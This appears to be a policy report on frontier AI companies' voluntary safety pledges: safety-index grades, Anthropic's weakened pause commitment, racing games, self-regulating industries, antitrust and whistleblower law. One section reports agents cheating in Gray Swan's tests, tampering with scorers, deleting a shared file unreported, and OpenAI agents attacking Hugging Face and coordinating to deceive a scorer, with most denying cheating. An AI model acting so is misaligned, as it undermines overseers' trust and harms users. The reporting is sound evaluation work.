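| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Signed at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D | Yes, as Google |
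| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F | Yes, as Zhipu |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F | Yes |

Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, only Meta improved, and four got worse. A one-step change could be due to the judges, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores is more informative than the changes. On the four-point scale underlying the letter grades, Anthropic scored highest at 2.66 and Mistral lowest at 0.33.

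The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make pausing conditional on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

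Retreats like these make it hard to measure whether companies keep their promises. A company that relaxes a rule before it applies has not broken it, and a checker who compares the company's conduct with the current text will find nothing wrong. A company could comply perfectly while promising less every year. Checkers therefore need to compare each version of a policy with earlier versions as well as with what the company does.

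### The promise to publish a framework

The Seoul promise to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit is easy to check. Seven of the nine companies in the index had signed it. Well over a year after that deadline, five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had frameworks and had recently published fuller versions. Of the other two, Z.ai had none, and the Future of Life Institute told Mistral to publish a full framework and governance structure.

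Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed, and neither has published a framework. This is only weak evidence that signing made a difference, because two non-signatories are too few to support much of a comparison, and the index leaves out nine of the sixteen Seoul signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and Samsung. The institute also notes that the five companies issued fuller versions of their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so legislators may deserve some of the credit.

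Besides publishing a framework, the companies promised to set thresholds meant to stop them from deploying a model that was too risky. The institute found no procedure in xAI's framework that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment. It also complained that the companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. xAI and Anthropic would look equally good in a simple count of published frameworks.

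### Comparing promises with how models behave

Wang and colleagues, like the Future of Life Institute, mostly assessed what companies say and how they are run. Neither set out to measure how a particular model behaves in use, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers not to treat the index as certifying a model's behaviour. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, gives some evidence on behaviour. One of its tests measures how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cheat to complete ordinary work.

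The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has run it on 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Other kinds of cheating include tampering with the scoring system.

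Habits like these can matter outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation. According to Faisal, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which a model cheated for each of 25 scenarios, then averages those shares. The averages ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. The next table shows some of them beside the two assessments of the companies.

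| Developer | White House pledges, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5); 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Google | 77% | C | 8.0% to 19.5% (Gemini 4 models); 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The measures agree in part. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places in the cheating test, and xAI did badly in both that test and the index. But one of Google's models cheated more often than xAI's, which readers could not have predicted from Google's grades. Cheating rates among Google's models differ by more than 50 percentage points, so good company-wide policies evidently don't guarantee good behaviour from every model.

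A company can keep the White House pledges and still release a model that cheats, because the pledges set no limit on how often a model could misbehave. For example, a developer could measure a cheating rate of 60%, publish it and release the model. Publishing the rate would still have some value, because it would inform the public.

One cheating test is a narrow measure of safety, and its results are imprecise. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models may not mean much. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks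 in July and found that all of them cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. A rate of 0.8% in Gray Swan's scenarios may therefore not carry over to other work.

Faisal also reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is working on new tests with Nvidia, whose models it also grades. Despite these ties, the firm publishes results that could embarrass potential customers.

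### What the spread means for a system that depends on willingness

The case for relying on voluntary practice looks strongest if we consider only the leading companies, which publish a good deal and let outsiders test their models. They also build many of the most capable systems, so their restraint may prevent more harm than a weaker developer's would. But the public is exposed to every developer's models, and good safety practices on average offer little protection from the worst of them.

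Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a model that could cause a disaster. Four of the models each have a 1% chance of causing one in a given year, and the fifth has a 20% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%. If the four careful developers all halve their risk, this falls only to about 22%. If the careless one halves its risk, it falls to about 14%. The effect of voluntary safety work therefore depends on who does it, and extra effort from careful companies can reduce the total risk less than a modest improvement at a careless one.

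The evidence suggests that some companies are more willing than others to keep their voluntary promises. The companies that signed the White House pledges first tended to score best on them. Z.ai signed the agreement at Seoul, which carried no penalty for breaking it, and still had no safety framework two years later.

A bad grade carries no penalty, so it has to reach people who can act on it. The 2018 Corporate Accountability Index, which graded telecommunications and technology companies on how well they respected users' rights, offers some precedent. In a study cited by Wang and colleagues, Kogen read internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index had given social movements clear and newsworthy information they could use.

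The spread can also help people who want to turn promises into legal duties. Once one company has shown that a safeguard is practical, its rivals will find it harder to tell a legislature that it is impossible. But laws alone do not produce good results everywhere. The Future of Life Institute points out that Mistral, the leading European developer, came last even though the European Union is ahead of most of the world in regulating AI. Some of the EU's compliance deadlines were still approaching when the institute collected its evidence, so it is too early to count Mistral's grade as a failure of the law.

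## Why pressure from rivals and governments weakens one company's promises

The four companies with the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's index have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Restraint puts a company at a disadvantage, and how much depends on what everyone else does. Given these companies' grades, that explains their decisions better than indifference to safety does.

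### A race between two companies

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each have a powerful new model, and must either hold it back for more safety work or rush it out. Both would rather hold back together than rush together, because a disaster would hurt them both. But a company that rushes alone takes the other's customers. In the table, the first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

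| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B holds back, company A gets 4 points by rushing and 3 by holding back. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by holding back. Either way, A gets one more point by rushing, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 2, although they would have got 3 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when both companies understand the danger.

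A penalty *p* greater than 1 for rushing reverses the result. A now does better by holding back whether the other company holds back (3 instead of 4 − *p*) or rushes (1 instead of 2 − *p*). With a penalty of 1.5, rushing alone brings in only 2.5, so both companies hold back and get 3.

Now suppose that A, but not B, belongs to a club that penalizes its members 1.5 for rushing. B faces no penalty, so it rushes. A gets 1 if it holds back and 0.5 if it rushes and takes the penalty, so it holds back. A ends up with half of the 2 it would have had without the club, while B's payoff doubles from 2 to 4. A would therefore gain by leaving the club, if it is free to do so.

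Companies that face each other repeatedly have another way to avoid a race. Each can hold back as long as the other does, and rush in every later round once the other has rushed. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with this one. If both keep holding back, each gets 3 per round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A company that rushes first gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good as rushing if δ is at least one half. Informal cooperation can therefore work without a formal penalty, but the companies must be able to see what the other is doing and must care about later rounds. A developer that expects the winner of this round to stay ahead permanently will give later rounds little weight.

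The game leaves out the public, which may lose far more from a rush than either company. It also assumes that both companies would rather hold back together than rush together. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated might prefer that both rush, and would then have no reason to join a club.

### When pledges work in a simulated race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a more detailed race, in which two teams work through many rounds towards a large prize. Safe work costs money and moves at speed 1, while unsafe work costs nothing extra and moves at a faster speed *s*. If the winner worked unsafely, there is a probability *r* that a disaster wipes out everything it gained. The paper simulates a population of 100 teams that tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

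Two careless teams work *s* times as fast as two careful ones, but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *r*. When the prize is large, carelessness therefore leaves the pair better off if *s*(1 − *r*) is greater than 1. In the paper's main example, careless work is 1.5 times as fast, which produces three zones:

- If the risk of disaster is below about 33%, the teams do best by taking it.
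- If the risk is between about 33% and 78%, they would do best if both were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway.
- If the risk is above about 78%, carefulness spreads without any enforcement.

Han and colleagues then let teams pledge to work safely. A pledge takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team breaks its pledge, either the other team or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A team that punishes the other also loses some speed itself. A team that never pledged can cut corners freely. Pledges made unsafe work less common in the middle zone, while risk-taking continued in the low-risk zone. Punishing all unsafe work, whether or not a team had pledged, could suppress risk-taking in the low-risk zone too, which the paper calls over-regulation.

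Pledges needed an effective sanction. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat, some teams pledged and then cheated. Pledges also worked because they were conditional. In the lower part of the middle zone, the teams that did well worked safely only with a partner that had pledged and unsafely against everyone else, so a team that refused to pledge gained no lead over them.

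The simulation counts only the racers' welfare, however. In it, a one-in-four chance of disaster is worth taking because the careless team loses only its winnings and bystanders are unharmed. If bystanders can die, fewer risks are acceptable, and the case for leaving alone companies that never pledged is weaker. The paper supports a system that companies may choose to join, with penalties for those that join and then break their commitments. The White House and Seoul pledges had no such penalties.

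### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

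In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk, but that this would not make it acceptable for its own models to do so. It allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the terms of the game, Anthropic was promising to hold back even if B rushed, and to accept a payoff of 1. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

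Anthropic widened the exception in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the new clause, which said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to. Anthropic would then admit how high the overall risk was and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate. Few readers seem to have noticed the change, and the main text gave them little reason to notice it. As late as May 2025, the policy still opened by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

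Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It called this a collective action problem, and said the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

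In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic also said that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests could not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This left Anthropic with little clear evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

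Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by writing easy requirements for the higher levels, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

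*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, reports another justification: declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A promise to stop at the first sign of danger can also discourage a company from looking for such signs.

Competition explains only part of this. Ambiguous tests would be a problem even for a developer with no rivals. The 2024 exception already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a careless rival got ahead, although version 3.0 describes the previous policy as taking no account of what others did. The exception did not cover Anthropic crossing a threshold first, so if Anthropic was in the lead, it would have been the one that had to stop. Mowshowitz thought in April 2026 that Anthropic was arguably in the lead.

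Anthropic had also hoped to set off a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its safeguards, and to some extent they did. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed its example. But publishing a framework is much easier for a company than stopping work on its next model, and Anthropic decided it could not stop work alone.

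### Promises that depend on competitors

In place of the general promise, version 3.0 has an appendix of commitments that apply in three situations:

1. Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay for as long as it takes to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
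2. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
3. A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

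The commitment about careful competitors is substantive because it requires Anthropic to accept a payoff of 3 when it could get 4. The appendix does not cover a close race against at least one careless rival, where the temptation to rush is greatest. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it did not say which.

The burden of proof also favours going ahead, because both of Anthropic's promises to delay require clear or strong evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether a commitment applies, so it will usually be free to continue. It could instead have promised to delay unless it had strong evidence that a rival was being careless.

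This is close to the strategy that did well in Han and colleagues' simulation, where successful teams were careful only with careful partners. But both teams there had pledged, and a team that broke its pledge lost speed. No other company has to sign Anthropic's appendix, and nobody slows Anthropic down if it breaks a commitment or misjudges a rival.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

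OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's exception from 2024 more than its current appendix. According to Williams and Freund, the difference is where a company starts. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead. OpenAI's clause is therefore stricter on paper than Anthropic's current appendix, but both companies judge for themselves whether their conditions are met. If several companies adopt clauses like OpenAI's, one developer's careless release can also loosen the promises of all the others at once.

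### Did Anthropic do the right thing?

Many critics accepted that the old promise was unworkable but still objected to how Anthropic had used it. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of the company, who says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Some staff had dismissed people who doubted this. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should lose trust for breaking a promise people relied on, though he does not think it should pause merely because it once said it would. He now treats whatever Anthropic calls a commitment as a statement of intent.

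Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thinks the new policy is better, conceded much of this. He wrote that the original text and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this showed poor judgement. He also saw some benefit in the failure, because trying precise thresholds in a voluntary policy showed their flaws before any legislature had written the thresholds into law.

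Williams and Freund worry more about how Anthropic's retreat will affect governments and other companies. A pause would have given governments a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk but justifies releasing the model anyway is unlikely to alarm anyone as much. Other companies may also cite Anthropic's retreat to weaken their own policies, without copying its new disclosures. And a company that believes only joint action will work ought to campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

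They still cautiously side with Anthropic. They had always doubted that it would pause, and they prefer an open admission to a promise that it would either break or use the exception to avoid. They also note that it did not lower any existing safeguard.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the decision more bluntly to TIME, in remarks Mowshowitz quotes. He said the company felt that "it wouldn't actually help anyone" for it to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the reasoning of the two-company game, and it is sound within limits. But a company that simply wanted to keep selling would say the same thing, so outsiders cannot learn much about Anthropic's motives from his remarks.

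A company can sometimes do some good by stopping alone. If the leading developer were four months ahead of its nearest rival and paused for four months, it would lose its lead, but the world would have four more months to prepare for the dangerous capability. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is clearly ahead depends on this reasoning. The case for carrying on is strongest when several companies are level, and weakens as the gap between them grows.

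### When the government penalises restraint

A company that turns down business for safety reasons loses revenue to rivals that accept it. A government can also impose costs directly, as happened in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to the court's account, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred customers from using Claude to wage war with lethal autonomous weapons or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans.

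In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

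The meeting took place on the day that version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped Anthropic's promise to pause, took effect. The timing looks like a coincidence rather than a sign that the company gave in to government pressure. According to Thomas, Anthropic was discussing a policy along the lines of version 3.0 as early as January 2025.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision in court. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it two to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could apply well beyond this contract, because many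 voluntary safeguards, such as the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses against jailbreaks, depend on the developer keeping some control over its model after a customer starts using it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The company also says the ruling conflicts with one by a federal court in California. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, that court found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's broader warning that American businesses would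 risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

The panel's ruling still stood in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

Anthropic kept this promise even though doing so hurt the company, which counts against the view that companies always give way. But this promise was easier to keep than the one about pausing. It named two specific uses and applied immediately, and signing the new term would plainly have broken it. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for this, and says he has more hope for stands a company takes now than for promises about what it will do later.

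But Anthropic's refusal limited only what Anthropic would supply, and a competitor that accepts any lawful use can take the work. In the two-company game, if a government fines a company one point for holding back, the payoff for holding back falls to 2 if the other company also holds back, and to 0 if it does not. Rushing is then worth two points more in either case, so a penalty for rushing has to exceed 2 instead of 1.

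The government's position has some merit because elected governments, unlike a supplier's executives, answer to voters for how they use force. Someone who wants public control of AI could reasonably object to a private company deciding what the military may lawfully do with it. But the dispute is a problem for those who expect governments to make companies more careful, since here an elected government used its power against a company's restrictions.

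### Two industries that policed themselves

If single companies can't resist pressure from rivals and governments, a whole industry might police itself. Two American industries tried this after disasters, with very different results.

In 1979, after the March accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the utilities that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees tells its story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' realization that one more bad accident at any plant might end nuclear power for all of them.

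Every nuclear utility joined. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, some borrowed from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. It keeps the results from the public, but chief executives learn in front of their peers how their plants compare. A bad grade can also affect a utility's insurance.

INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can close a plant. In Rees's account of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the utility's board, and the top executives left. Peer pressure became much more effective once the regulator had shown that ignoring it could lead to a shutdown.

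Rees gives INPO much of the credit for the industry's safety improvements in the 1980s. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every utility belonged, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the commission was tightening its own supervision at the same time.

The chemical industry's programme is easier to assess because many companies stayed out. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. In 1988 the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, which required members to adopt principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In its early years, members did not have to let outsiders check whether they followed the codes, and they faced no explicit sanction if they didn't.

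Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with other US chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report by law and allowing for differences such as size and type of business. Members polluted more on average, and King and Lenox found no sign that joining made them improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. A company with a poor record could join and benefit from the programme's reputation without changing much.

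Companies did not join at random, so a comparison like this cannot fully isolate the programme's effect. Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that membership made pollution worse, but that members' plants had fewer accidents. One plausible reason is that an accident damages a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. If so, self-regulation without sanctions works best where companies already have selfish reasons to be careful.

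### The Frontier Model Forum and competition law

AI's nearest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum supports safety research and publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information could help sustain informal cooperation, because companies can reward each other's restraint only if they know about it.

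The Frontier Model Forum lacks most of what made the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations effective. It does not inspect or grade its members, and it has no announced penalty for a member that behaves carelessly. Its six members at the end of 2024 did not include xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek, so a penalty would not have applied to them. It also has no regulator behind it with power comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut down a plant.

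AI companies would also find it harder to copy INPO's inspections. In the 1980s most electric utilities had local monopolies, so an engineer who inspected another utility's reactor was not helping a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. Anthropic had METR redact some evidence, which it presumably would not want a team from Google to see.

What happens to one AI developer does affect the others to some extent. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and at least one other developer promised embedded evaluators. But each company negotiated its own terms with the evaluators, whereas the utilities had set up a single inspectorate for all of them.

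Even if every developer wanted to slow down, competition law would make it risky for them to agree to do so. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agree to delay their products look a lot like a cartel agreeing to limit supply. A safety motive is not much of a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a rule that stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that competitive bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to weigh whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

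Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between rivals. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after finding that they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on using technology to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Companies can use meetings about safety technology to hold it back, and a pact among leading AI developers could protect them from smaller rivals without making anyone safer.

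Many forms of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Companies can generally share information about security flaws, help write technical standards and lobby together for a law that binds them all. Each company can also publish a policy that depends on what its competitors do, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, provided that it sets the policy independently.

An agreement among rivals to hold back and penalise anyone who does not would solve the two-company game, but it also carries the greatest legal risk. A court might be more lenient toward a short pause in response to a specific danger than toward an open-ended one, but no company can be sure of that in advance. In the engineers' case, the Supreme Court said that people who think competition is harmful in a particular industry should take their argument to Congress, which can grant an exemption.

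## What one engineer can do: objecting, reporting and resigning

Rivals and governments can push a company to take risks that some of its engineers think are unacceptable. An engineer acting alone can object inside the company, report the problem to somebody outside it, or resign. Each option reaches a different audience and poses a different danger to the engineer.

### Objecting inside the company

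For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked 115 software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they did about it. They ran the survey between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Respondents had been coding for 17 years on average. Military uses worried them most often (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

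Whether a company acted on an objection depended a good deal on how much of its business the objection threatened. One engineer spotted a problem in safety simulations for construction cranes. There had been several well-publicised crane accidents, so his company investigated and found a data entry error. The same engineer also worked on software that rounded property coordinates, which could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He suggested adding a "maybe" for properties near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An interviewee at a payday lender saw no point in objecting at all, because he objected to the company's whole business.

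Some engineers succeeded by giving a reason that managers already cared about. One feared that software for identifying faces would be used for surveillance, so he argued that the team was understaffed and persuaded his managers to switch to the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. This tactic works only when the safer option also takes less work. Another engineer refused to roll out a rushed update to hospital software and dared his manager to fire him, and management reconsidered.

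Money was the most obvious reason for keeping quiet. Engineers with savings and no dependants found it easier to act than those supporting a family. Immigrants on work visas risked having to leave the country if they lost their jobs and did not quickly find new ones. Some people feared bad references, and a director told one interviewee that their career in the aid sector was pretty much over. Hostile managers discouraged objections, and people also held back to avoid upsetting friendly ones. Raising concerns also made several engineers anxious or depressed.

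Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics training and checklists are not enough, because they help engineers notice problems without giving them the power to fix them. The study cannot show how common such experiences are, since its participants chose to take part and only one worked for a big technology company at the time. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) gives some idea of how common the concerns are, citing a 2024 survey of 421 developers in which over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

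Researchers at frontier AI companies are usually better paid and harder to replace than the people in these studies, so they risk less by speaking up. But a researcher who thinks the company should not train its next model is in much the same position as the engineer at the payday lender.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, also objected to work her employer was unwilling to give up. Her own job was using AI to make electricity grids more efficient. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she wrote to her team in August 2025 about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel. Google has said that this work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military uses. A senior manager refused to let her raise the contract in a team meeting. Liguori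 says that when she posted links to news articles containing the word "genocide", the company deleted them under a rule against aggressive language. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose, despite a petition that she and more than 600 colleagues had signed. She resigned on 20 October.

### Going outside, and contracts that forbid it

An engineer who gets nowhere with managers can go to a regulator, a legislator or the press. Until May 2024, OpenAI discouraged this by asking departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, and AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the value of the shares he risked at nearly $2 million. After the terms became public, OpenAI told former employees that it would not hold them to the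 promise or take their vested shares.

Kokotajlo and twelve others signed the June 2024 open letter known as Right to Warn. They argued that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable to the public. They said ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

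The signers asked for limited freedom to speak. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets and that staff should use the proposed anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

Six of the thirteen signers were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at a frontier company. Former employees could evidently speak more freely than current ones, and OpenAI had by then dropped its restrictions on those who had left.

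Google DeepMind's contracts went further in one respect, because UK staff had agreed when they were hired not to criticise the company for life. Liguori ignored this clause and spoke to the BBC. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to be fired, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Her case led colleagues to check their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause. One employee told The Washington Post that even if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

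In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) adds that Google had recently removed the lifetime ban from contracts for new employees, but that existing staff wanted it out of theirs too. Steinhorn reports that by December the company was considering amending the old contracts. The staff have good reason to insist, because until Google changes the contracts they have only another voluntary promise, which doesn't protect people who want to criticise the company while they still work there.

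### What whistleblower law covers

Legislators have since dealt with part of the Right to Warn signers' complaint. The table compares a state law, a European one and a proposal in the US Congress.

| | Who is protected | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate |
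| The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and in some cases the public |
| The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from May 2025 | Employees and contractors | AI security flaws, breaches of federal law, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, the attorney general, Congress, or people in the company |

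SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic risks. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which excludes many serious harms. The act's protection also leaves out engineers who build models but have no responsibility for safety. They must rely on an older California law that protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking.

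Of the three, only the European directive protects some disclosures to the public. A worker can generally go public if the authorities have failed to act within three months, or straight away if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. If the employer then dismisses the worker, it must prove it had another reason. But the directive works through the national laws of EU members, so it offers little to an engineer employed in San Francisco or London.

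The bill in Congress comes closest to what the Right to Warn signers wanted from the law, because it would protect people who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop employers from using contracts to make staff give up this protection. It would not protect a warning posted on social media.

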